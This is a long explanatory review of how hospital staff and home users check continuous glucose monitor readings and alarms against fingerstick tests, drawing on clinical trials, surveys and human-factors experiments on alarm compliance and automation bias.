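Some hospitals compare the sensor with a fingerstick at set times and let staff use the sensor's readings alone as long as the two agree. This practice, which they call validation, became common in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, when every hourly fingerstick meant another trip into an infectious patient's room.

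The San Diego protocol covered 35 patients on insulin drips, most of them on ventilators. For each new sensor, nurses had to do two fingersticks or other bedside blood tests at least an hour apart. Both results had to be above 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L), and the sensor readings had to be within 20% of them. Nurses could then enter sensor readings directly into the software that calculated the insulin rate. They repeated the comparison every six hours. If the sensor failed, they went back to blood tests until it passed again.

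This permission did not apply when the reading was low. The alarm sounded at 100 mg/dL, well above the level of a true low, and the nurse then had to do a blood test. If that result was also under 100, the nurse paused the insulin and tested twice more at 15-minute intervals. Because nurses could skip blood tests when readings were normal or high, the protocol replaced about ten of the usual twelve hourly tests in a 12-hour shift, which fits Giovannetti and colleagues' estimate that it could save 50 minutes.

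*Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* (Davis, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which the sensor controlled an insulin pump, so sensor errors mattered more. Eighteen patients at three US hospitals used the system on ordinary wards. Nurses compared the sensor with a fingerstick six times a day for the first nine patients. After a safety review, they skipped the two overnight comparisons for the other nine. The sensor passed if its reading was within 20% of the fingerstick, or within 20 mg/dL (1.1 mmol/L) when glucose was under 70 mg/dL. A new sensor had to pass before the pump could run automatically.

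If a later comparison failed, nurses had to use fingersticks to calculate mealtime insulin, but the pump could keep adjusting background insulin from that sensor if the investigators allowed it. A sensor had to be replaced only after 24 hours without a pass. The rule was stricter for low alarms. At any sensor reading under 80 mg/dL (4.4 mmol/L), the nurse did a fingerstick and treated the patient only if it confirmed the reading.

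Of 597 comparisons in the trial, 83.8% met the standard, so roughly one in six failed. The 83.8% figure overstates the sensors' accuracy, because Davis and colleagues left out four sensors that staff had replaced over validation or calibration problems. One sensor read 75 to 175 mg/dL (4.2 to 9.7 mmol/L) below the fingerstick at two scheduled comparisons in a row. An error that size can make a high glucose look dangerously low and lead the pump to withhold insulin the patient needs.

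In San Diego, a sensor could pass only when blood glucose was above 100 mg/dL, and Davis and colleagues told nurses not to compare readings while glucose was changing fast. A pass was therefore little evidence that a sensor was accurate near the alarm level or during a rapid change. Both teams were right to require a new test for every low reading, even from a sensor that had just passed.

### Whether nurses follow the protocols

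Most published evidence on adherence consists of counts of nurses' blood tests, and it suggests that nurses tested more than the protocols required. In one study reviewed by Logothetis and colleagues, Sadhu's team followed 11 intensive care patients and found that testing fell by a third by the second day of using the sensor for treatment. Nurses still did more tests than the guidelines called for, and did so inconsistently.

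Chow and colleagues studied 30 patients and found that testing fell in half of them, but the daily average rose from 5.5 tests to 6.9. They attributed the rise partly to distrust of an unfamiliar device. Nurses were also spending long periods in patients' rooms for other reasons, so an extra fingerstick took little effort.

In the study by Faulds and colleagues, nurses trusted the sensor more as they gained experience with it. On the first day, they based 41% of their insulin changes on the sensor alone, and from the second day to the fifth, 63%. Average daily blood tests fell from 12 to 7 by the second day and to 4.9 by the fifth. Some nurses remained wary of the differences between sensor and meter readings, and kept testing as often as the hospital's usual insulin protocol required.

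In San Diego, all 20 nurses surveyed said they preferred using the sensor with blood tests to using blood tests alone. In the trial by Davis and colleagues, 6 of the 16 patients who answered the questionnaire found the number of fingersticks burdensome, but none complained about the number of alarms.

Nurses who do more tests than they need to are not complacent about the sensor overall, but they could still leave particular alarms unchecked. A nurse who does ten routine tests a day may not do one when the sensor reads low at 4 a.m. In the newborn study, staff had switched the alarms off and looked at the sensor once an hour, so they missed some brief dips. They let others pass if the baby seemed well and a recent blood test had been normal. This was defensible with so many false lows, but it left each nurse to judge whether to check.

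None of these studies reports the share of audible low alarms that led to a fingerstick within, say, ten minutes. The Manchester team came closest, since they had timed sensor readings and a database of fingerstick results. A log of when each alarm sounded would have let them separate the tests that alarms prompted from those nurses would have done anyway.

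## Whether people at home check before they act

People at home did fewer fingersticks than instructed, while nurses tended to do more than their protocols required. When US labels still included an instruction to confirm sensor readings by fingerstick, only about a quarter of adults in one large survey said they always did so before taking insulin. A later trial found that adults at low risk of severe low blood sugar did as well without the routine check, provided they still tested in certain situations.

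### What users said under the old labels

*REPLACE-BG* (2017), the report of that trial, gives results from a survey of 999 adults who used a CGM, run by the T1D Exchange, a US registry of people with type 1 diabetes. In the survey, 26% said they always did a fingerstick before a bolus, a dose of insulin for a meal or to bring down high glucose. Another 41% said they dosed on the sensor alone more than half the time. The remaining third skipped the check sometimes, but no more than half the time.

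Those answers are about insulin, and people may respond to low alarms differently. In a separate survey of 222 Dexcom users, 50% said they would treat a low alert at night without a fingerstick, while 34% said they would take insulin for a high reading without one. The difference makes sense, since taking insulin needlessly is more dangerous than eating needlessly.

Pettus and Edelman, two endocrinologists who have type 1 diabetes, helped run the survey of 222 users. In *Recommendations for Using Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring (rtCGM) Data for Insulin Adjustments* (2017), they explain that they wanted to learn from successful users, meaning people with good glucose control, few lows and no severe ones. Someone who had trusted a bad reading and ended up unconscious would not have qualified, so the survey can't show that the behaviour users reported was safe. Both doctors had also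 worked as consultants for Dexcom, which paid for the article.

These users departed from the standard instructions in other ways too. Diabetes Digest's *How is continuous glucose monitoring data being used?* (2015) reports that 57% kept a sensor in for longer than the recommended seven days, and 32% for more than 11. Almost all had raised the low alert from its default of 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L) to between 60 and 100 mg/dL (3.3 to 5.5 mmol/L). The higher setting gives them less reason to do a fingerstick. If an alarm sounds at 80 mg/dL and the meter shows 88, the wearer may still want a few sips of juice, because glucose could be falling.

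Respondents also considered the direction of glucose when deciding how much insulin to take. In one scenario, the sensor showed 220 mg/dL (12.2 mmol/L), which a fingerstick had confirmed, and its arrows showed glucose rising fast. Respondents said they would increase their usual correction dose by 140% on average, with answers ranging from 0 to 600%. The guidance at the time suggested an increase of about 20%. A single fingerstick can confirm the glucose reading but not its direction, so even people who did the required check could take a large dose based mainly on the sensor.

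These habits are all self-reported. Nobody checked the answers against the respondents' meter records, and people who knew the official rule may have overstated how often they followed it. Pettus and Edelman also cite a survey of 1,613 CGM users in the T1D Exchange, about half of whom said they did fingersticks "less often" or "much less often" when using a sensor. Their answers don't show which tests they dropped. Someone who stopped testing at random times but still tested before every dose would give the same answer as someone who stopped confirming anything.

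Many users probably had to work out their own rules. According to Pettus and Edelman, clinics taught people how to insert and calibrate a sensor but gave them little or no guidance on how to act on its readings.

### A trial without routine checks

*REPLACE-BG* recruited 226 adults with type 1 diabetes at 14 US clinics between May 2015 and March 2016. It randomly assigned 149 to act on the sensor alone and 77 to use the sensor with fingersticks, and followed both groups for 26 weeks. Everyone used an insulin pump and a Dexcom G4 sensor with new software. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* reports that this software cut the sensor's average error from 13% to 9% in 2014 without changing the hardware.

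The group using fingersticks had to test with every bolus, whenever they treated a low or tried to prevent one, and at bedtime. The sensor-only group had to test in seven situations. The table gives a likely reason for each.

| When the sensor-only group had to test | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| For 12 hours after inserting a new sensor | Sensors are less accurate at first |
| On sick days, for example with vomiting | Illness makes glucose and insulin needs less predictable |
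| For 4 hours after taking paracetamol | It can make the sensor read too high |
| With symptoms of a low, if the sensor reading was neither low nor falling fast | The sensor may have missed a low |
| 20 minutes after treating a low, if the reading had not begun to rise | The person may need more sugar, or the sensor may be lagging |
| Before a bolus, if the sensor read above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L) | A falsely high reading could lead to a large, needless dose |
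| If the sensor read above 300 mg/dL (16.7 mmol/L) while fasting, or for an hour during the day | A real high this large may mean the body is short of insulin |

The last rule applied to both groups. If the fingerstick confirmed a reading above 300, the participant tested for ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. A large build-up causes diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

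None of the seven rules required a fingerstick before eating in response to a low alarm. Participants ate first and did a fingerstick 20 minutes later only if the sensor reading had not started to rise. The first section suggested the same order for someone with impaired awareness who lives alone.

Records from the participants' meters show that the sensor-only group averaged 2.8 fingersticks a day and the other group 5.4. Both figures include the two daily tests needed to calibrate the sensor. Excluding those, the sensor-only group did about 0.8 tests a day and the other group about 3.4.

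The main outcome was time in range, the share of time the sensor read between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). It averaged 63% in the sensor-only group and 65% in the other group, both unchanged from the start of the trial. After adjusting for the difference at the start, the researchers found no difference between the groups. Based on the confidence limit, a loss of more than 2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, was unlikely. That is well within the 7.5 points, or 1 hour 48 minutes a day, that they had decided beforehand to accept.

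Time spent low barely changed in either group. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL went from 2.9% before the trial to 3.0% with the sensor alone, and from 3.6% to 3.7% with fingersticks. Only one person, in the fingerstick group, had a severe low, and no one in either group developed ketoacidosis. The two groups had similar scores on a questionnaire about fear of lows, so giving up routine checks did not seem to make people more anxious.

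### How far the result reaches

The trial was far too small to compare rates of severe lows. The sensor-only group had none in about 74 person-years of follow-up. When there are no events, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the follow-up time, which here is about 4 per 100 person-years. The fingerstick group had one severe low, a rate of about 2.6 per 100 person-years. The true rate could easily have been higher without fingersticks than with them.

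The researchers also excluded the people most likely to have a severe low. They turned away anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from a low in the previous three years, or had needed someone's help with one in the previous year. They also excluded people with marked unawareness of lows and those whose sensor readings were below 60 mg/dL (3.3 mmol/L) more than 10% of the time.

A trial period before the main study, called a run-in, narrowed the group further. To continue, volunteers generally had to do at least four fingersticks on 90% of days. Of the 276 people who started the run-in, 24 had to leave because they tested too little, six because they spent too much time with glucose below 60 mg/dL, and 20 dropped out for other reasons. The remaining 226 had shown that they would test when told to, so they were probably more likely than most wearers to remember a fingerstick after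 taking paracetamol or changing a sensor. The run-in also provides rare observed evidence about testing at home, since about one volunteer in 11 tested too little even when a place in the trial depended on it.

Another weakness is that the trial relied on the sensor's own readings to measure glucose control. If a sensor read 1 mmol/L too high all week, a wearer who trusted it would tend to keep their blood glucose 1 mmol/L lower than they intended, while the sensor showed them in range. To catch such errors, the trial also used HbA1c, a laboratory measure of the glucose attached to haemoglobin in red blood cells, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Average HbA1c did not change in either group. That makes a large, lasting error unlikely, but a few nights of dangerously low glucose would hardly affect a three-month average.

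The two daily calibration tests also offered some protection. Participants were not supposed to use them to choose a dose, but they would have noticed if the meter showed 6 and the sensor 12. People whose sensors need no calibration don't get that regular comparison. The trial therefore supports dropping the routine check before each decision for people who still test twice a day and follow the seven rules, but it doesn't show that they could do without a meter.

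### People at higher risk

A later study included many people of the kinds the trial had left out. *Non-adjunctive continuous glucose monitoring for control of hypoglycaemia (COACH)* (Beck, Kelly and Price, 2022) followed adults on insulin who had not used a real-time CGM before. Participants based their insulin doses on fingersticks for six months, then on the sensor for the next six. Of the 519 who completed the study, 32.8% had impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia and 33.5% had type 2 diabetes.

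The researchers counted lows that required another person's help or caused a seizure or loss of consciousness. These fell from 0.08 per person in the first six months to 0.03 in the second. Across 519 people, the drop from roughly 42 events to 16 is too large for chance alone to explain.

But COACH did not test the value of confirming a reading. Participants had fingersticks and no sensor to guide them in the first phase, then a sensor with alarms and arrows that they did not need to confirm in the second. The benefit of the sensor could have hidden some harm from acting on its readings unchecked. To measure that harm, researchers would need a third phase in which the same people wore the sensor and confirmed its readings by fingerstick, as the fingerstick group did in *REPLACE-BG*.

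COACH also had no separate comparison group. Some people may have started using a CGM because of a recent bad run of lows, in which case the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The 519 don't include people who dropped out. Industry funded the study, according to its public registration, Dexcom's *Continuous Monitoring and Control of Hypoglycemia (COACH)*, and two of the study's three authors worked for Dexcom.

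Chao, Andrade and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing non‐adjunctive CGM safety at home and in new markets (ANSHIN)*, studied adults with poorly controlled diabetes, another group that the earlier trial had missed. Their average HbA1c was 9.8%, compared with 7.0% in the earlier trial. For 20 days, the 77 participants relied on fingersticks while wearing a sensor whose readings they couldn't see. For the next 16 weeks, they acted on the sensor's readings unless one didn't match their symptoms or expectations.

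Average glucose improved a good deal, but time below 3.9 mmol/L did not change significantly. The rate of severe lows fell by 74%, from 67 per 100 person-years in the first 20 days to about 18 in the following 16 weeks, when participants used the sensor. Those rates are based on only three and four severe lows, and the first 20 days were probably just unlucky. Only three participants had reported any severe low in the six months before the study, or about 8 per 100 person-years if each had one. The study gives some reassurance that acting on the sensor did not cause many severe lows in this group, but not much, because it had only 77 people and no comparison group.

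### How often people test now

Since the label change, acting on the sensor has become normal practice for many users. After a year in a US trial of people aged 14 to 25, 97% were using the sensor instead of fingersticks to make treatment decisions (Messer, Bauza and colleagues, 2023, *Adolescent- and Young Adult-Reported Outcomes and Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Features*). Participants needed an HbA1c between 7.5% and 11% to enter the trial, so they were not chosen for good control (*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Provides Durable Glycemic Benefit in Adolescents and Young Adults*).

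Fingerstick testing fell most among people with type 2 diabetes who used a flash monitor, a sensor that the wearer scans to get a reading. In a study covered by *A review of flash glucose monitoring in type 2 diabetes*, 139 people went from 3.9 fingersticks a day to 0.2 over a year, or about one every five days. At that rate, they could not have been confirming most of their readings. Their time in hypoglycaemia fell over the same period.

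Other users still test fairly often. Elizabeth Holt of LifeScan and her colleagues surveyed 605 CGM users on insulin. MDedge's *Diabetes patients satisfied with continuous glucose monitors* reports that 32% did more than six fingersticks a week. Although 90% thought most sensors were accurate, 42% suspected that accuracy varied from one sensor to the next. LifeScan, which paid for the survey, makes fingerstick meters, so it had a commercial interest in finding that people still needed them.

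The same caution applies to a 2023 survey of 453 mainly British CGM users, which another meter maker, Ascensia, ran with a diabetes magazine. Its results are more useful here because it asked people why they tested. Wilde, in *Ascensia Survey Results*, reports these answers, and respondents could give more than one:

| Reason for a fingerstick | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Unsure whether the sensor reading was right | 61% |
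| Waiting for a new sensor to settle down | 39% |
| Glucose rising or falling quickly | 28% |
| Calibrating the sensor | 25% |
| Deciding on an insulin dose | 13% |

Most of these users did fingersticks only when something unusual prompted them. Just 13% tested to decide on a dose, although the old US labels had required a fingerstick for every dosing decision, and 22% did no fingersticks at all.

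People with more experience were less likely to have given up testing. Among those who had used a CGM for over two years, 20% did no fingersticks, compared with 34% of those in their first year. If wearers simply grew complacent as months passed without trouble, we would expect the opposite. Experienced users may have learned when sensors go wrong, or they may have started on older sensors that needed more fingersticks and kept the habit.

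There is less information about low alarms. In a US survey of 394 people, mostly with type 1 diabetes or caring for someone who had it, CGM users described responding to an alert and then confirming it with a fingerstick. Healio's *Survey reveals how hypoglycemia is referred to, treated in real world* (2020) does not give the share who did this, but it reports that respondents began treating a low at 72 mg/dL (4.0 mmol/L) on average and didn't feel low until about 64 (3.6 mmol/L). Feeling well is therefore weak evidence that an alarm is false, because people usually decide whether to eat before they would feel low.

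Families with congenital hyperinsulinism, the condition in the Manchester study, appear to check much more. In a UK survey, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Management of Congenital Hyperinsulinism*, 70% said they always confirmed CGM readings with a meter. They have good reason to, given how many sensor lows proved false in Manchester. Yet 74% said they did fewer fingersticks than before. Both answers could be true if families had replaced routine tests with tests prompted by the sensor.

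### Over-trust or good judgement

Users in the early surveys may have trusted the sensor too much. The manufacturer instructed them on the label to check, most did not always do so, and no trial had yet shown that skipping the check was safe. Alternatively, after months of comparing the two devices, they may have judged correctly that a routine fingerstick rarely changed what they did. The trial results fit that second reading, but they came later and only from people at low risk.

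For low alarms, the second interpretation is more convincing. At the PPV of about 87% that Dexcom reports for its G7, the invented penalties from the first section average 1.3 for eating at once and 2 for checking first. Older sensors were less accurate, so more of their users would have gained from a check, but skipping it would usually have led to little more than a needless snack.

The case is weaker for insulin. In a simulation that Choudhary and Amiel cite, acting on the sensor alone became much riskier when its average error was above roughly 10%. The 2014 software update brought the Dexcom G4's average error below that level. A person who dosed without checking was therefore taking a bigger risk in 2013 than in 2015, although the label was the same in both years. Someone who had done so for a year on the older software without harm might have concluded that it was safe when they had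 only been lucky.

Whether users tested in exceptional cases matters more than how often they skipped the routine check. Someone who doses on the sensor most days, but tests when they are ill or have just changed the sensor, is following much the same rule as the trial's sensor-only group, unlike someone who never tests. The early figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of user. Wilde's figures suggest that both exist, since only 39% reported testing while a new sensor settled, something the trial required for 12 hours. Some of the others may have avoided large doses during that time, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

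Interviews also suggest that some people don't know how large sensor errors can be. In *Continuous Glucose Monitors Among Adults With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, participants trusted the sensor more than their meters, partly because they liked having a single value instead of different results from different fingers. The researchers thought participants did not fully appreciate that a sensor can be off by 15% at around 100 mg/dL. A device that gives only one number can seem more reliable because nothing contradicts it. The younger people with type 1 diabetes interviewed for *Toward Diabetes Device Development That Is Mindful to the Needs* were warier. Most used fingersticks as a backup when they doubted the sensor, and several trusted their own bodies and the meter more.

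In *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience*, a woman with type 1 diabetes describes getting urgent low alerts from her sensor when she did not feel low. A fingerstick showed her glucose was 400 mg/dL (22.2 mmol/L). Eating sugar would have pushed it higher when she needed insulin. The trial's seven rules would not have required her to test before eating, because the rule about symptoms covered only a person who felt low while the sensor did not show it. She would probably have found the error 20 minutes after eating, if the sensor reading had not risen. Pettus and Edelman recommend a fingerstick whenever readings and symptoms disagree, which would have caught the error at once.

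That rule can't help people with impaired awareness as much. For them, a falsely high reading is more dangerous than a false low alarm. They may take too much insulin and not notice the low that follows, and the faulty sensor may not sound an alarm. About 170 people with impaired awareness completed COACH, but none of them used the sensor with routine fingersticks, so the study can't show whether a check before each dose would have prevented some of the remaining severe lows.

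## What makes people check an alarm: laboratory experiments

Surveys of CGM users can't separate the reasons people skip a check. Someone who eats without doing a fingerstick may trust the alarm, dislike the pain or be busy with something else. In a laboratory, researchers can change one of these at a time. Four experiments at the Technical University of Berlin found that people who could check an alarm quickly usually did, even when nine alarms in ten were false. Making the check longer had little effect, but people checked less when they had another task. In related experiments, people who had seen the system fail were more careful about that kind of failure.

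### The cry-wolf effect

In much of the early research on alarms, people had no way to check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews this work before reporting the Berlin experiments. In a study by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested people with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. When half the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about half.

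Probability matching gives worse results than the best fixed rule. If 30% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time. A person who responds to a random 30% of alarms is right only 58% of the time, because (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.58. This comparison assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a true alarm is much worse, the best fixed rule is to respond to every alarm.

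An alarm setting that produces more false alarms can still be better, because it also misses fewer real events. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them of possible conflicts. One setting gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts in 80 encounters. A more sensitive setting gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

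Pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, although its PPV was only slightly lower (72% compared with 78%). Yet they controlled the joystick better and judged conflicts more accurately with it, probably because they spent less time looking for conflicts that the alert had missed. Responding late may also have helped, since it is easier to tell whether two aircraft will come too close once they are nearer.

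### The simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues recruited 256 students for four experiments, and each student took part in only one. Participants played the operator of a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where an automatic system assessed their contents. A green light meant the container was fine, and a red light was the alarm. The participant had five seconds to let the container pass or send it back for rework.

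Meanwhile, they had to do subtractions to order supplies. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and gained 1.5 for each correct order. The points counted towards a bonus that could more than double their base pay of €7.

The system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and varied how many containers were bad, which changed the PPV just as the frequency of lows does for a glucose sensor. They assigned each participant to one of five groups.

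| Bad containers per 100 | Alarms per 100 | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 18 | 47 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 33 | 53 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 54 | 62 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 81 | 72 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

Participants practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision. The researchers then told them exactly how often the system was right, so they knew its PPV far better than CGM wearers do.

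### With no way to check

The 56 participants in the first experiment had no information except the lights. At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, 16 of 21 responded to nearly every alarm. At PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90% of alarms: seven of 12 at a PPV of 0.1, five of 11 at 0.3 and four of 12 at 0.5.

This is an extreme cry-wolf effect, but ignoring the alarms was a reasonable choice under these rules. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring an alarm was right nine times out of ten. At 0.5, ignoring and responding were equally accurate, and ignoring left more time for the subtractions. Participants in the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed more orders than those in the other two.

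Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and not others, usually more often than the PPV justified. At a PPV of 0.3, they responded to 47% of alarms on average. Responding to that share at random would make about 51% of decisions correct, compared with 70% for ignoring every alarm. The remaining three responded to almost every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of these people were reluctant to ignore a warning, even when ignoring it would have earned them more.

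When nobody can check an alarm and missing a real one could be disastrous, the researchers recommend requiring operators to respond every time. Airline pilots already have to do this for alerts from the system that prevents mid-air collisions. A CGM wearer who has run out of test strips is in a similar position, so eating at every low alarm would be a sensible rule.

### With an eight-second check

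In the second experiment, 80 new participants also had a button for checking. They selected the container from a menu, waited two seconds for an image of its heat distribution and then decided. The image was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders.

The researchers expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and less at either extreme. They were right about the upper half of the range. At 0.9, following the alarm without checking was the most common response, although most people still checked some alarms. But at 0.1 and 0.3, the easy check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Participants kept checking almost every alarm, even though most checks showed nothing wrong. Only two people in those groups ignored more than half of their alarms in the second round of 100 containers, and nobody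 ignored more than 90%.

Participants therefore made better decisions when most of their alarms were false. The next table compares their accuracy with the best they could have done by following one fixed rule without checking.

| PPV | Best fixed rule without a check | Correct without a check | Correct decisions in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore every alarm | 90% | 98% |
| 0.3 | Ignore every alarm | 70% | 95% |
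| 0.5 | Either | 50% | Between 87% and 95% |
| 0.7 | Follow every alarm | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | Follow every alarm | 90% | 87% |

Accuracy was lowest at a PPV of 0.7 because people skipped some checks while three in ten alarms were still false. Checking an alarm always led to the right decision, but following one without checking led to a mistake whenever the alarm was false. At a PPV of 0.1, people checked nearly every alarm and so made few mistakes.

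The result at 0.9 needs a further explanation, because following every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. Participants must have let some true alarms pass. One possible reason is that 72 of every 100 containers in that group set off an alarm, so a person busy checking one could run out of time for the next.

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks at low PPVs over-checking, because the time could have gone into other work. A rough calculation from their averages supports this only at the lowest PPV. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, people who could check completed about 61 orders per round, compared with 75 for people in the first experiment, and so lost about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, checking instead of ignoring every alarm produced three or four more correct decisions, worth about 13 points. At 0.3, it produced about 12 more, worth about 47 points. The comparison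 is between different groups of people, but checking at 0.3 very probably gained more points than it lost.

For glucose alarms, over-checking of this kind should be rare, because an untreated low is so much worse than a needless fingerstick.

Participants also treated the two kinds of mistake differently. Following an alarm without checking it at a PPV of 0.9 carries a 10% risk of being wrong, and so does ignoring one at a PPV of 0.1. Many people accepted that risk when the mistake would be a needless rework, but few did when it would be a missed bad container, although either mistake lost them two points. The story about a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it. If so, people would treat false glucose alarms more readily than the harm from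 each mistake would justify.

Participants could also check green lights, and small changes in the NPV had large effects on how often they did. They checked almost none when 2% of green lights were wrong, but about 40% when 7% were wrong. A few misses seem to have reduced their reliance on green lights more than many false alarms reduced their compliance with alarms, at least when checking was easy.

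### A longer check and a busier operator

The third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds by having its 60 participants examine pressure as well as temperature. They checked slightly less than people in the second experiment, but their checking varied with PPV in much the same way. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The extra effort reduced checks of green lights more than checks of alarms.

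An increase from eight to 14 seconds is small, so this result is weak evidence about checks that take minutes, such as the bedside glucose tests in San Diego. Six extra seconds did not discourage checking, but a delay of minutes could well do so.

In the fourth experiment, another 60 people had a third task, replacing the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds. People now followed most alarms directly at a PPV of 0.7 as well as at 0.9. At 0.1, they began ignoring alarms again, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. Checking was still the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5. People also checked fewer green lights. When 7% of the green lights were wrong, people checked only about 9% of them, compared with 40% in the second experiment.

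This was partly a sensible use of limited time, because a check is least useful when the alarm is almost certainly true or almost certainly false. But people still checked more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, although the risk of guessing wrong was the same.

For a nurse with several patients, or a parent with two children, other demands may therefore matter more than whether the test takes ten seconds or twenty. A hospital that wants staff to confirm more low alarms might do better to give someone time for it than to buy a faster meter. The experiments can't settle this, since they did not compare the effects of check length and extra work over realistic ranges.

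### Complacency and automation bias

The fourth experiment fits earlier research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. In an experiment with prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. But neither harder tasks nor interruptions made these mistakes more common. The results may differ because people can go back to the prescription after an interruption, whereas the extra task in Berlin went on throughout the session.

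People also adjust how closely they watch a system based on how often it misses something. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tracked the eye movements of 65 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to steer, manage fuel and watch four engine gauges for faults. Four groups had an alarm that missed between one and five of every 16 gauge faults, and a fifth group had no alarm.

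Every group with an alarm caught more faults, counting those the alarm found, than the group without one. But by the end, students with the worst alarm were looking at the gauges as much as those with no alarm, and were paying much less attention to steering. They caught 75% of the faults their alarm missed, while students with the best alarm caught 51%, or 20 of 39. This difference could be due to chance, because the best alarm missed so few faults, but it is in the direction we would expect if reliable alarms make people complacent. The most reliable alarm misses the fewest faults, but its users are probably the least likely to catch each one it misses.

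Automation bias can also lead people to disregard their own senses. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. A computer aid improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without an aid, often following its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The woman in the previous section who got urgent low alerts without feeling low faced a similar conflict, but she did a fingerstick before acting.

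In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, the bias was stronger when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. This suggests that wearers might be more likely to act without checking when an alarm tells them to eat than when it shows only a glucose reading. The evidence is mixed, though. In the 2012 paper's own experiment with 56 students, complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much of the work the aid took over.

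Designers have tried graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is. For example, an amber light might mean a possible problem and a red one a likely problem. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their aircraft alert. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey combined graded alarms with a way of checking them. When checking became more burdensome, graded alarms were still no better than simple ones. CGMs have separate low and urgent-low alarms, but these show how low the reading is, not how likely it is to be right.

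### Training with failures

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Experiments in which people experienced real failures during training suggest this is too pessimistic, although the benefit was narrow.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid sounded an alarm and named the fault. Students could open gauges and graphs to see whether it was right. During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults, and the researchers made sure they noticed.

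In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one miss during the test had nearly closed the gap.

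The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. At the end, the aid sounded an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Before that, both groups had looked at about 60% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students received wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

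The study had only 23 usable participants, so its percentages are imprecise. But in both experiments, people learned to distrust the part of the system that had failed them. A CGM wearer who has had ten false alarms may become good at checking alarms and still never test when no alarm sounds. In ordinary use, wearers can discover false alarms by fingerstick, but they seldom learn of missed lows, which they discover only if they have symptoms or happen to test.

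Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar spacecraft simulation to see how long the effect of a failure lasts. For half of their 88 students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. It then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already experienced a failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

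A long run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis that followed. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. This is evidence against the idea that people grow more careless with every success, but the numbers are small and the longest session lasted two hours. In the longer sessions, trust in the aid slowly recovered after an early failure while checking stayed nearly complete, so people can evidently regain trust in a device and still check it.

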